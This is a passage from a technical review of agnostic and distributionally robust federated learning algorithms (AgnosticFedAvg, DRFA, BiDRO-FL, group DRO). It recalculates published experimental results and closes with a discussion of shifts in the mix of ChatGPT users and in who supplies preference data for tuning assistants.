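1. The server divides each domain's weight $\lambda_i$ by the average number of examples that recent rounds contained from that domain. The result, $\alpha_i$, is the weight of a single example.
2. It picks clients at random and sends them the model and the list of α's.
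3. Each client counts its examples in each domain, measures the received model's total loss on each, and adds up the α's of all its examples. This sum, β, is the client's own weight.
4. The client trains for one or more passes over its data, with each example weighted by its α. It returns its new parameters, β, the domain losses and the domain counts.
5. The server averages the parameters, weighting each client by β. It divides each domain's total loss by its count and uses the results to update λ.

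Suppose the domains are chat and email, with weights of 0.5 each, and recent rounds averaged 8,000 chat examples and 2,000 email examples. An email example then counts four times as much as a chat example (α is 0.00025 compared with 0.0000625). A client with 100 examples of each has a β of 0.03125, and one with 200 chat examples and no email examples has a β of 0.0125.

The server has to rely on past counts because it receives the current ones only when the clients report back. If a round contained 4,000 email examples, email would have two-thirds of the influence instead of half. Random errors like this even out. But when domains are countries in different time zones, the mix of phones changes with the hour, and the average over recent rounds always lags behind it.

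The rule for λ is the same multiplicative one that Hedge uses:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_i\, e^{\gamma_\lambda L_i}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, e^{\gamma_\lambda L_j}}$$

With two domains, each round multiplies the ratio of the harder domain's weight to the easier domain's by $e^{\gamma_\lambda \times \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the difference between their losses. Ro and colleagues trained a model on the Stack Overflow questions and answers for 1,500 rounds with $\gamma_\lambda = 0.005$. If both weights start at 0.5 and the gap stays at 0.2, about the gap between the two domains under pooled training, each round multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.001}$. After 1,500 rounds the ratio is $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, and the harder domain's weight is 4.48/5.48, or about 0.82. The last column of the table shows the result of the additive rule of Stochastic-AFL with the same step size.

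| Rounds | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

As with Hedge, the gap shrinks in real training. With a constant gap of 0.02, the weight would reach only 0.54 after 1,500 rounds. A small step size therefore implicitly limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, and a developer who wants the full worst-case guarantee should check that λ has stopped changing before training ends.

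The algorithm puts rare domains at a disadvantage. If a round contains no examples from a domain, the server sets that domain's loss to zero, as if the model predicted it perfectly. When the other domains have losses of around 4, which is typical for a next-word model, this cuts the domain's weight by 2% relative to theirs. If the domain appears and its loss is 0.2 higher than the others, its relative weight rises by only 0.1%. A locale with 1% of the phones is missing from about 60% of rounds when each round uses 50 phones, so its weight would fall even if it were the hardest domain. Reusing the domain's last measured loss would avoid this.

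### Privacy and communication

The server needs only the sums, over clients, of the β-weighted parameters, the β's, the losses and the counts. AgnosticFedAvg can therefore run under *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the total of the clients' messages but not any single message, so the server never learns a client's domain. In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total.

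FedAvg sends the model to each client and back, which takes $2|W|$ numbers per client for a model with $|W|$ parameters. Ro and colleagues put the extra communication for agnostic training at $4p$ numbers per client for $p$ domains. For a model with 1.4 million parameters and three domains, that adds 12 numbers to 2.8 million. Clients also have to run the received model over their data once before training to measure its losses.

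Ro and colleagues show that AgnosticFedAvg's weighted average of client losses approximates the agnostic objective, but they do not prove that the algorithm converges. They tested it on a problem with a known answer, in which five groups of points on a line were distributed among 50 clients. The task was to find the position that minimizes the largest squared distance to any group's center, and the algorithm found it within 1,000 rounds.

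### Drift during local training

Taking several local steps per round saves communication but can make training converge to the wrong answer. Suppose two clients with equal weight train a single parameter $x$. Client 1's gradient is $x$, so its optimum is 0, and client 2's gradient is $4(x-1)$, so its optimum is 1. The best shared value is 0.8, where the gradients cancel. If each client takes one step of size 0.1 per round before the server averages, training converges to 0.8. With two steps per round it converges to 0.77, and with ten to 0.60. Client 2 gets close to its optimum quickly, so its later steps barely change $x$, while client 1's steps continue to move $x$ toward 0.

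Sun and Wei analyze the same effect when clients take local steps on both sides of a minimax game. They show that local descent and ascent with constant step sizes generally converges to the wrong point, even with exact gradients. Shrinking the steps over time fixes this but slows training. Their algorithm, FedGDA-GT, instead corrects each local step. Clients send their gradients to the server at the start of each round, and the server returns the average. At each local step, a client subtracts its own start-of-round gradient from its current gradient and adds the average. In the example, both corrected gradients are zero at $x = 0.8$, so neither client moves away from that point.

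FedGDA-GT reduces the error by a constant factor in each round, which is much faster than a 1/√T rate. The proof requires every client's objective to be strongly convex in the model and strongly concave in the adversary's variables, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The agnostic loss is linear in λ, so it is not strongly concave. Adding the chi-square penalty would make it strongly concave in λ, but the strong convexity condition would still rule out neural networks. Every client also has to take part in every round.

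### DRFA and the snapshot

Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, proved convergence for DRFA, an algorithm in which each client is its own domain, clients take local steps, and only some clients take part in each round. Local steps make it harder to update the mixture weights λ, which can change only when clients communicate. Stochastic-AFL adjusts λ in response to the losses of every intermediate model, but when clients take τ local steps between rounds, the server never receives most of those models.

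DRFA relies on the fact that the gradient for λ depends only on the model. Over τ steps with λ held still, the total ascent is the sum of the losses of τ successive models, and the server can estimate this sum from one of them:

1. The server draws $m$ clients with the probabilities λ, picks one of the next τ steps at random, and sends the clients the model and the number of that step.
2. Each client takes τ training steps. It returns its final model and a snapshot of its model at the chosen step.
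3. The server averages the final models into the next global model and averages the snapshots separately.
4. It sends the average snapshot to a new group of $m$ clients, chosen uniformly from all $N$. Each returns the snapshot's loss on a few of its examples.
5. The server multiplies these losses by $N/m$, sets the others to zero, takes an ascent step that is τ times the usual size, and projects.

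Suppose a client's loss is 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 over four steps, which sums to 6.8. Multiplying the loss of a randomly chosen snapshot by four gives an estimate of 8.0, 7.2, 6.4 or 5.6, which is 6.8 on average. Using only the last model would always give 5.6. The variance of the random estimate grows with τ², where τ is the number of steps, so τ cannot be too large.

DRFA samples clients according to λ, as in the Weighted method, so the server can average the returned models equally. But the server must select particular clients and keep a weight for each, so DRFA suits a group of hospitals better than millions of anonymous phones. Each round also transfers about twice as much data as a FedAvg round with the same number of clients, because clients return two models and the server sends the snapshot back out.

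For convex losses, Deng and colleagues prove that the error of DRFA after $T$ local steps shrinks as $T^{-3/8}$ with about $T^{3/4}$ rounds of communication, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ and $T$ rounds for Stochastic-AFL. They describe this as giving up some speed to reduce communication, but for a fixed target error the bounds give no reduction. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds with either algorithm, and about 215,000 steps with DRFA compared with 10,000 with Stochastic-AFL. Upper bounds can be loose, so local steps may still be useful in practice, but the theorem alone does not support using them.

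The guarantee also assumes that the gradients change smoothly and stay bounded. It gets worse as the clients' gradients differ more, and agnostic training is meant for clients that differ. The variant DRFA-Prox converges at the same rate when the objective includes a penalty on λ.

### Uncertain client data

Two algorithms from 2026 also account for uncertainty in each client's own distribution, using the combined set of Wasserstein balls and mixtures described earlier. Searching a ball of distributions is impractical, so both algorithms replace the ball constraint with a penalty. The adversary may change any training example, but incurs a penalty of $\rho_k$ times the size of the change, where $\rho_k$ can differ between clients. The search then splits into a separate problem for each example.

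Suppose the model predicts 0, the true value is 1 and the loss is the squared error. If the penalty is 3 times the square of the change to the true value, the adversary's best move is to change that value to 1.5. The loss rises from 1 to 2.25 and the penalty is 0.75, for a net gain of 0.5. With a multiplier below 1, the adversary would gain by moving the value as far as it could. For a fixed model, each multiplier corresponds to a ball of some radius. But the radius changes with the model, so the developer can no longer choose it in advance to match the coverage guarantee.

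*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* introduced BiDRO-FL in September. In every round, each client finds an approximately worst version of one example, takes one training step on it, and sends the server its model and its loss minus a penalty for changing the example. The server averages the models with the weights λ and takes an ascent step on λ. For convex losses with bounded values and gradients, the error is of order $T^{-1/2} + \epsilon$, where ε is the accuracy of the search for the worst example.

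In November, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* introduced BiDRO-FedAvg, which adds DRFA's client sampling, local steps and snapshot. Its error is of order $T^{-3/8} + \epsilon$. The proof also assumes that each client's robust loss is smooth and that the penalties for perturbing examples are large enough to give each example a single worst-case version. The table omits constants and ε.

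| Algorithm | Clients training in a round | Local steps | Error after $T$ steps | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-AFL | one per domain, or one in all | 1 | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| DRFA | a sample | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{-3/8}$ | 10,000 |
| BiDRO-FL | all | 1 | $T^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | a sample | $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-3/8}$ | 46,000 |

The errors in the table measure two different quantities. The theorems for Stochastic-AFL and BiDRO-FL bound the expected worst-case loss of the trained model. The theorems for DRFA and BiDRO-FedAvg bound the largest expected loss over the mixtures, which is a weaker guarantee. If half of all training runs produced model A and half produced model B, the expected loss would be 0.5 on each domain, but every run would yield a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

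### Neural networks

Almost all of these guarantees assume convex losses, so they do not cover neural networks. Mohri and colleagues trained neural networks with Stochastic-AFL but proved no guarantees for them. The exception is DRFA, for which Deng and colleagues show that training on smooth non-convex losses approaches a *stationary point* of the worst-case loss, where no small change to the model reduces that loss to first order.

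The worst-case loss Φ has kinks where one domain overtakes another, so its gradient is not always defined. The theorem therefore uses a smoothed version, the *Moreau envelope*:

$$\Phi_{1/2L}(w) = \min_v \big\{ \Phi(v) + L\,\|v-w\|^2 \big\}$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the gradients can change. If the envelope has a small gradient at $w$, then some model close to $w$ is nearly stationary for Φ itself. The squared gradient, averaged over the whole run, shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$ with about $T^{3/4}$ rounds. Halving it takes 256 times as many steps and 64 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many steps for the best methods they cite that run on a single machine. A stationary point can also be a poor local minimum, so there is no guarantee that the trained model comes near the lowest possible agnostic loss.

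### When the unknown is who takes part

The name AgnosticFedAvg is easily confused with "agnostic FedAvg", the subject of Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*. This is FedAvg with a plain average, and the unknown is which clients get through, so there is no adversary and no λ. It minimizes the participation-weighted loss described earlier, in which client $i$ has the weight

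$$p_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Pr(S)}{|S|}$$

where $S$ is the set of clients that get through in a round. Suppose clients 1 and 2 get through together in half the rounds, and client 3 gets through alone in the other half. All three take part equally often, but client 3 has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, because client 3 never shares a round.

For convex losses, the error relative to this weighted average shrinks as 1/√T over $T$ rounds. The weights depend on phone batteries and network connections, so the theorem describes what FedAvg does but doesn't show that this average is a good target. In tests with 100 clients and very uneven participation, plain averaging did better on this objective than a version that knew the participation probabilities and weighted clients by them. This is probably because clients that participate more often already have more influence, so weighting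 them by frequency counts their participation twice.

In *FedeRage*, Rahimi and Kalogerias add protection against bad outcomes while still assuming that participation is unknown. Part of the objective is the average loss over the worst fraction $a$ of small batches of data, which is a kind of superquantile. Each client keeps a loss threshold. It multiplies the training step by $1-\gamma+\gamma/a$ when a batch's loss is at or above the threshold and by $1-\gamma$ otherwise, where $\gamma$ sets how much the worst batches matter. With $a = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the multipliers are 5.5 and 0.5. The threshold rises after a high loss and falls after a low one, at rates that balance when a fraction $a$ of the batches exceed it. The server averages the thresholds along with the models, so each client sends one extra number.

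The error bound for convex losses grows by the larger multiplier, so these settings would need about 30 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The protection is relative to participation, since no client's share can exceed $p_i/a$. A client with $p_i = 0.01$ can reach a share of 10%, and one that never participates stays at zero.

AgnosticFedAvg, which Ro and colleagues designed for unknown mixtures, also corrects for some uneven participation. If fewer phones from Argentina report back, the recent count for that domain falls and each of its examples gains weight, so the domain keeps the influence that λ assigns to it. The correction works only between domains. If the Argentine phones that report back are mostly new ones on good connections, the measured loss for Argentina reflects the model's performance for their owners. The model could perform much worse for people with older phones,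 and λ would not adjust for it.

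## What experiments found

None of the convergence theorems gives how much accuracy is lost to worst-case protection. Mohri and colleagues and Ro and colleagues measured that loss on six tasks between 2019 and 2021. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards: logistic regression, a small image network, and recurrent language models that read a sentence one word at a time. The absolute scores are therefore out of date, but each study's comparison of pooled and agnostic training on the same model is still informative.

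The design hardly varies. The researchers train one model on the pooled data, one agnostically over the full simplex and, in most cases, one on a single domain. They then test each model on held-out data from every domain. Neither paper calculates how common the hard domain must become before agnostic training pays off on average, but the published figures are enough to do so. Suppose the agnostic model is better by $g$ on the hard domain and worse by $c$ elsewhere. If the hard domain's share of users is $s$, the agnostic model has the better average when $s\,g > (1-s)\,c$, which means

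$$s > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*. All the break-even shares below are calculations from the papers' results.

### Census records and clothing

Mohri and colleagues trained logistic regression models on the Adult income data and averaged the results over 50 runs. Doctorate holders were the harder of the two domains. Agnostic training raised accuracy on them from 69.61% to 71.53% and lowered it on everyone else from 82.24% to 80.20%. The agnostic model is therefore more accurate overall only if doctorate holders make up more than 2.04/(2.04 + 1.92), or 52%, of the population. They make up 1.3% of the training data, and in a population with that share the agnostic model makes about 20 more mistakes per 1,000 people.

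A model trained only on doctorate holders reached 73.58% on them, so agnostic training captured about half of the available gain. The published averages imply that doctorate holders are about 1.1% of the test examples, or roughly 180 people in the dataset's standard test set, so the 1.92-point gain amounts to three or four more people classified correctly. Repeating the training 50 times does not reduce the uncertainty from such a small group if every run uses the same test set.

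Fashion-MNIST consists of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Mohri and colleagues kept the three on which an initial classifier did worst (shirts, pullovers and T-shirts) and treated each as a domain. Agnostic training raised accuracy on shirts from 71.2% to 74.5%, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.6% on pullovers and from 86.2% to 84.9% on T-shirts. Average accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%. If pullovers and T-shirts keep equal shares, average accuracy improves when shirts make up more than about 19% of the images. In this experiment they made up a third.

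The results vary a lot between runs. The paper reports ±7.8 for the pooled model on shirts and ±6.0 for the agnostic one. If these are standard deviations, the difference between the two 50-run averages is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real. But if a developer trained each model only once, the pooled model would do better on shirts more than a third of the time. The agnostic model's higher average accuracy is also surprising, because pooled training directly minimizes the average training loss over three equal domains. The explanation may be that lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, or that training results don't always carry over to test data.

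### Newspaper text and film dialogue

The third dataset in the 2019 paper imitates what people type on a keyboard in different apps. It combines about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue, averaging 8 words, with about 50,000 longer sentences of newspaper text. The researchers measured *perplexity*, the exponential of a language model's average loss per word. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training | Newspaper text | Film dialogue |
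|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 96.98 | 62.50 |
| Newspaper text only | 83.97 | 615.75 |
| Film dialogue only | 1,138.76 | 61.01 |
| Agnostic | 86.33 | 78.48 |

Agnostic training brought newspaper text close to what a specialized model achieves, and dialogue became considerably harder to predict. To find the break-even share, we have to convert the perplexities back to losses, because losses average across domains and perplexities do not:

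1. On newspaper text, the loss falls from ln 96.98 = 4.5745 to ln 86.33 = 4.4582, a gain of 0.1163.
2. On dialogue, it rises from ln 62.50 = 4.1352 to ln 78.48 = 4.3629, a loss of 0.2277.
3. The break-even share is 0.2277/(0.2277 + 0.1163), or 66% newspaper text, counted in words.

At that share, both models have an average loss of 4.426, a perplexity of 83.6. Averaging the perplexities directly would have given a share of 60%. On the combined test set, the agnostic model's perplexity was 79.98, compared with 68.18 for the pooled model. Judging from the published scores, newspaper text supplied about 20% of the words in that set. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this experiment.

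### Stack Overflow and handwriting

Ro and colleagues tested AgnosticFedAvg with many more clients. Their first task was next-word prediction on Stack Overflow answers and questions, with 50 clients per round. Under pooled training, answers were harder to predict, with a perplexity of 53.1 compared with 43.4 for questions. Agnostic training lowered perplexity on answers to 51.9 but raised it on questions to 52.7. It therefore gives a lower average perplexity only when answers make up more than about 89% of the mixture. They make up 57% of the training sentences, and at that share agnostic training raises the average from about 48.7 to 52.2.

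The worst case hardly improved. Questions became the harder domain, so the higher of the two perplexities fell only from 53.1 (answers) to 52.7 (questions), with a standard deviation of 0.36 over three trials for the latter. The lower of the two accuracies fell from 24.5% (answers) to 23.5% (questions). The gap between the domains did shrink from 9.7 to 0.8, as Ro and colleagues emphasize, but nearly all of the narrowing came from worse performance on questions.

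A model trained only on answers had a perplexity of 52.9 on answers, barely better than the pooled model. Answers appear to be intrinsically harder to predict, and in that case minimizing raw losses worsens performance on other domains for little gain. Surprisingly, the agnostic model beat the answers-only model on answers. Ro and colleagues suggest that questions contain useful features that pooled training weights poorly. Another possible explanation is that the answers-only model trained on fewer sentences in the same number of rounds.

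Results were better on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, here from 500 high-school students and 2,900 census workers. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% on the students and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% on the census workers, so worst-domain accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 82.6% to 84.9%. Standard deviations over three trials were between 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gain and the loss would cancel out in a test population with 31% of images from students, who supply about 10% of the training images.

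| Experiment | Hard domain | Break-even share | Share in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Doctorate holders | 52% | 1.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shirts | 19% | 33% |
| Newspaper text and dialogue | Newspaper text | 66% | about 20% of test words |
| Stack Overflow | Answers | 89% | 57% |
| EMNIST | High-school writers | 31% | 10% |

The Adult, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST rows use accuracy, and the others use loss. The agnostic model has the better average on the existing mix only for Fashion-MNIST. For the other datasets, the hard domain would have to grow to between 1.6 and 40 times its present share before the same was true. A developer who cares about the average needs a reason to expect such a change before choosing the agnostic model, but one who must give every group a decent result can ignore the column.

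### What the comparisons leave out

The experiments changed the whole procedure at once, so the results for each domain do not isolate the adversary's contribution. Ro and colleagues do not state the starting mixture weights. If AgnosticFedAvg started with equal weights on EMNIST, high-school writers began with five times the influence they have in pooled training, before the adversary adjusted any weights. The adversary may even have reduced that influence. With 10 writers drawn at random per round, about 20% of rounds contain no high-school writer, and each such round lowers their weight.

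Comparison with a model trained with fixed, equal weights would have separated the two effects, but neither federated paper includes that baseline. Group DRO did beat it on MultiNLI, as described earlier.

The experiments also lack a baseline model that receives the domain as an input, although AgnosticFedAvg already requires every client to know the domain of each example.

None of the six tasks involved a population that had shifted after training. The researchers measured performance on each domain separately, using held-out data. Results for other mixtures can be calculated from these measurements, assuming the domains themselves stay the same.

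### The Spanish keyboard trial

The largest experiment used real phones. Ro and colleagues trained a next-word model for Spanish keyboards over 3,000 rounds with 500 clients each, in which 1.5 million clients processed about 141 million sentences. The domains were Argentina, the United States and some of the countries that share the locale code es-419, for Latin American Spanish. Their paper reports these perplexities:

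| Training | Argentina | es-419 group | United States | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 56.0 |
| Argentina only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Agnostic | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 60.6 |

Agnostic training is meant to lower the highest perplexity among the groups, but in Ro and colleagues' experiment the highest of the three rose. They present the result as a success because perplexity for Argentina, the hardest locale under pooled training, fell from 56.0 to 53.4, while perplexity for the es-419 group rose from 50.5 to 60.6. The learner could have chosen the pooled model, which has a lower maximum, so the trained model cannot be the agnostic solution, at least as measured on this test data.

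The agnostic model also performed much worse than the baseline on average. To match it, Argentina would have to supply 78% or 79% of the words, depending on how the remaining users divide between the other two locales.

The mixture weights were probably far from equilibrium. At the agnostic solution, only domains with the maximum loss carry weight. Argentina's loss ended up 0.13 below that of the es-419 group, so at equilibrium Argentina would have had no weight. Yet the trained model resembled the one trained only on Argentina. Its increase in loss was 88% as large as that model's on the es-419 group and 94% as large in the United States.

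There are several ways to arrive at such weights:

- **The weights may have overshot.** Under the multiplicative rule, a domain's weight depends on the sum of its losses over all previous rounds. If Argentina's loss was 0.10 higher than the es-419 group's for 2,000 rounds, a reversed gap of 0.13 would need about 1,540 rounds to cancel the effect, and training lasted only 3,000. AgnosticFedAvg also returns its final model, while the guarantee for Stochastic-AFL concerns the average over the run.
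- **The weights may hardly have moved.** If they started out equal and Argentina supplied a small part of the data, its influence would have been too high from the beginning, and a small step size would have kept it there.
- **The example weights may have been wrong.** The counts behind them lag the daily change in the mix of phones, so a locale can receive more influence than λ assigns to it.
- **The adversary may have seen different losses.** It responds to the loss on phones that are training, and the ranking of the locales there may differ from the ranking on the test data.

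The paper doesn't report the step size for λ or its final value in this trial, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. A plot of λ and the three training losses over the rounds would probably show which one is. The paper also doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, but the 20% rise for the es-419 group is so large that it is unlikely to be chance.

Which locale is hardest also depends on the measure. Ro and colleagues report accuracy, the share of words the model predicts correctly, and under pooled training Argentina was the easiest locale by this measure, at 11.9%. The United States was the hardest, at 10.5%, and agnostic training lowered its accuracy to 9.6%. Accuracy is arguably closer to users' experience, because they see the suggested words but not the probabilities behind them.

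The trial showed that AgnosticFedAvg can run on a large population of phones and can improve performance on a locale more than training on that locale alone does, but not that it protects the worst-off locale. Although the trial used live phones, the published results cover only perplexity and accuracy, not whether people typed faster or accepted more suggestions.

### Federated studies from 2025 and 2026

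A simulation in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (November 2026) changes the client mixture after training. Six clients represent markets from emerging to late-stage, and a linear model predicts demand. The emerging market supplies 60% of the training data and the late-stage market 2.5%. These shares are reversed in the test population, and the customers within most markets also change somewhat. The table gives the mean squared error over ten runs, with every client participating in each round.

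| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0352 |
| Stochastic-AFL | 0.0148 |
| DRFA | 0.0148 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | 0.0136 |

Agnostic training cuts the error by more than half here, and allowing for uncertainty in each client's own data reduces it slightly further, by about half the standard deviation between runs. When the researchers varied the size of the shift, FedAvg had the lowest error if the mixture stayed the same. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error once the shift was halfway complete, when the late-stage market's share had risen from 2.5% to about 31%. The simulation also suits agnostic methods because a linear model is too simple to fit a nonlinear demand curve in every market at once.

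The comparison in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* is weaker. On a synthetic regression task with five clients, the average error over 20 runs was 0.0047 for its new algorithm, BiDRO-FL, and 0.0132 for agnostic training without protection against errors in the clients' data. But the researchers took the test's mixture weights from BiDRO-FL's final iterate, so they tested every method on the population BiDRO-FL had just trained for. They also left out FedAvg, so the result does not show whether agnostic training beats pooled training.

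Bai and colleagues used three small public datasets, on heart disease, breast cancer and the age of abalone. They divided each at random among three clients and added noise to one client's training data and to the test data. Their method was more accurate than agnostic training and DRFA in most of the noisy settings, though the paper shows this only in graphs. The random split makes the clients alike apart from the noise, so the experiment tests resistance to corrupted measurements and barely tests robustness to an unknown mixture of clients.

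The most favorable recent evidence comes from a system in which each client keeps its own model. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* tests this system on recordings of brain activity from 20 musicians, classifying each recording as one of four emotional states. Adding half of the worst client's loss to the training objective raised accuracy for the worst-off musician from 37.4% to 48.1%, averaged over five random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±2.4 points. Average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.3%.

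There was no trade-off because the musicians do not share a model. Extra weight on one musician affects the others only through a penalty that keeps neighboring models similar. This fits the earlier argument that agnostic training involves a trade-off when one model has to serve conflicting domains.

Federated learning researchers have also begun to fine-tune large pretrained models, and two papers from 2026 disagree about how this affects the worst-off client. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports that pretrained models widened the gap between the average and the worst client on AG News, a news classification dataset, when clients had extremely different data. The result persisted at lower learning rates but comes from a single random seed. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) used five random partitions of the same dataset with equally uneven clients. With FedAvg, a pretrained model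 suited to the subject matter raised the worst client's accuracy by about 12 percentage points on AG News, 5 on tweets and 21 on medical text. With Ditto, which personalizes the model for each client, the pretrained model lowered the worst client's accuracy by 20 to 52 points. The second paper has the stronger design. Neither paper trained against the worst mixture, so they show only that the choice of starting model can affect the worst-off client more than agnostic training did in the earlier experiments.

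### Large networks that fit every group

Work on group DRO, the centralized version of agnostic training, suggests that the method can fail altogether for large models. Sagawa and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network and the language model BERT to convergence with the usual settings. With both ordinary training and group DRO, the models fitted the training data almost perfectly and did well on average in testing but badly on the worst group, and group DRO brought no improvement.

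This happens because the adversary weights groups using only their training losses. Suppose a network has a training loss of 0.001 on both a common group and a rare one, but test error rates of 3% and 40%. Both training losses are already so close to zero that multiplying the rare group's loss by 20 barely changes the gradient. The failure comes from the gap between training and test results, which is wider for the rare group because the network has memorized its few examples instead of learning something that generalizes.

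Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They either used a much stronger ℓ₂ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, or stopped training early. The groups' training losses then stay above zero and differ, so the mixture weights matter again. With this regularization, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on their three datasets, and average accuracy stayed high.

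A follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), varied the size of the network. With ordinary training, worst-group error was near or above that of random guessing at every size. Small networks trained on reweighted data had much lower worst-group errors, 25.6% on a dataset of celebrity faces and 26.6% on one of birds. On synthetic data, the ordinary model with the lowest average error, 9.0%, fitted its training data perfectly but misclassified more than 48% of the worst group. A developer who looked only at average error would therefore choose a large model and miss the problem.

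*STaR-DRO* (2026) also found an effect of regularization when it applied a variant of group DRO to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. With stronger ℓ₂ regularization, the range of validation losses across groups narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The paper describes this as roughly halving the spread, but the spread fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08. The robust method was the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stronger regularization would have helped without it.

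The federated experiments of 2019–2021 largely avoided the problem, because a logistic regression model or a small recurrent network cannot memorize data from tens of thousands of people or 136 million sentences. A group of hospitals that fine-tunes a large pretrained model on a few thousand scans could run into it. Phones are partly protected because clients in AgnosticFedAvg measure losses before they train and most phones take part only once, so the adversary updates λ using losses on examples the model has not yet seen. Hospitals take part in every round, so their losses soon come from examples the model has already trained on. They could keep the losses informative by setting aside some examples and using only those to update λ.

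## Assistants with a shifting user population

The federated experiments mostly measured each group's loss separately, so the effect of a changed mixture has to be calculated from those losses. The mixture of users of AI assistants has already changed a great deal.

### How the mix has moved

OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures that chief executive Sam Altman gave on stage and Willison (2025) recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. In September 2026 OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Even if nobody stopped using ChatGPT in between, about a third of the 1.2 billion were not weekly users in October 2025.

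The mixture weights of ChatGPT's user population changed because some groups grew faster than others. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied consumer use from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, inferring gender from first names. In early 2023, about 80% of weekly users had typically male names, according to a news report from Harvard (2025), where one of the researchers works. The share of typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Adoption also grew over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that use changed too, with messages unrelated to work rising from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

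A rise in women's share from 20% to 52% corresponds to a chi-square divergence of 0.64. A developer in early 2023 would have needed a radius that large to include the population of July 2025. The rise from 37% to 52% corresponds to a divergence of 0.10. Neither change affects the agnostic loss unless the model performs differently for men and women, which the study did not measure.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different study despite the title), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their full histories. Over three years, the share of "expressing" conversations, in which users mainly reflect, vent or play, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also rose within individual users' histories, so new users do not explain all of the increase. The participants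 came from a crowdsourcing site and two-thirds were men, so the figures are not nationally representative.

The national pattern can also depend on where the conversations come from. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzes 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and finds that Australian use is more oriented towards work and practical tasks than global use. But people contributed to WildChat through a non-standard interface, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that such collections lean towards technical users, so the Australian difference may partly reflect who used that interface.

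### Who supplies the preferences

Developers tune an assistant on *preference data*, pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one labeled. The people who choose the labels may not resemble the users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) relied on about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) later gathered preferences from a broader group of 1,500 people from 75 countries.

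The rater is often a language model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, describe a growing reliance on language models to write answers and simulate preferences, because human labels are slow and expensive. The pooled mixture in such a dataset depends on who is hired and which model does the labeling, much as the mixture of data used to train a keyboard model depends on which phones are charging at night.

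Federated learning can collect preferences from the users themselves. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), Wu, Liu and colleagues have each client train a small model, called a selector, to pick the better of two answers. The server combines the selectors and uses the result to tune the language model, so the comparisons never leave the clients. One version groups clients with similar preferences and trains several selectors. The method averages over clients rather than training against the worst mixture, so a small group can still be outvoted.

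### What a domain, a loss and a weight would be

For an assistant, a domain could be the users who write in one language, a group of users with similar preferences, or one kind of use, such as coding. Users correspond to clients, but the developer usually stores their conversations on its own servers, so it can use group DRO without federated training rounds.

A common choice of loss comes from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the *margin* is

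$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

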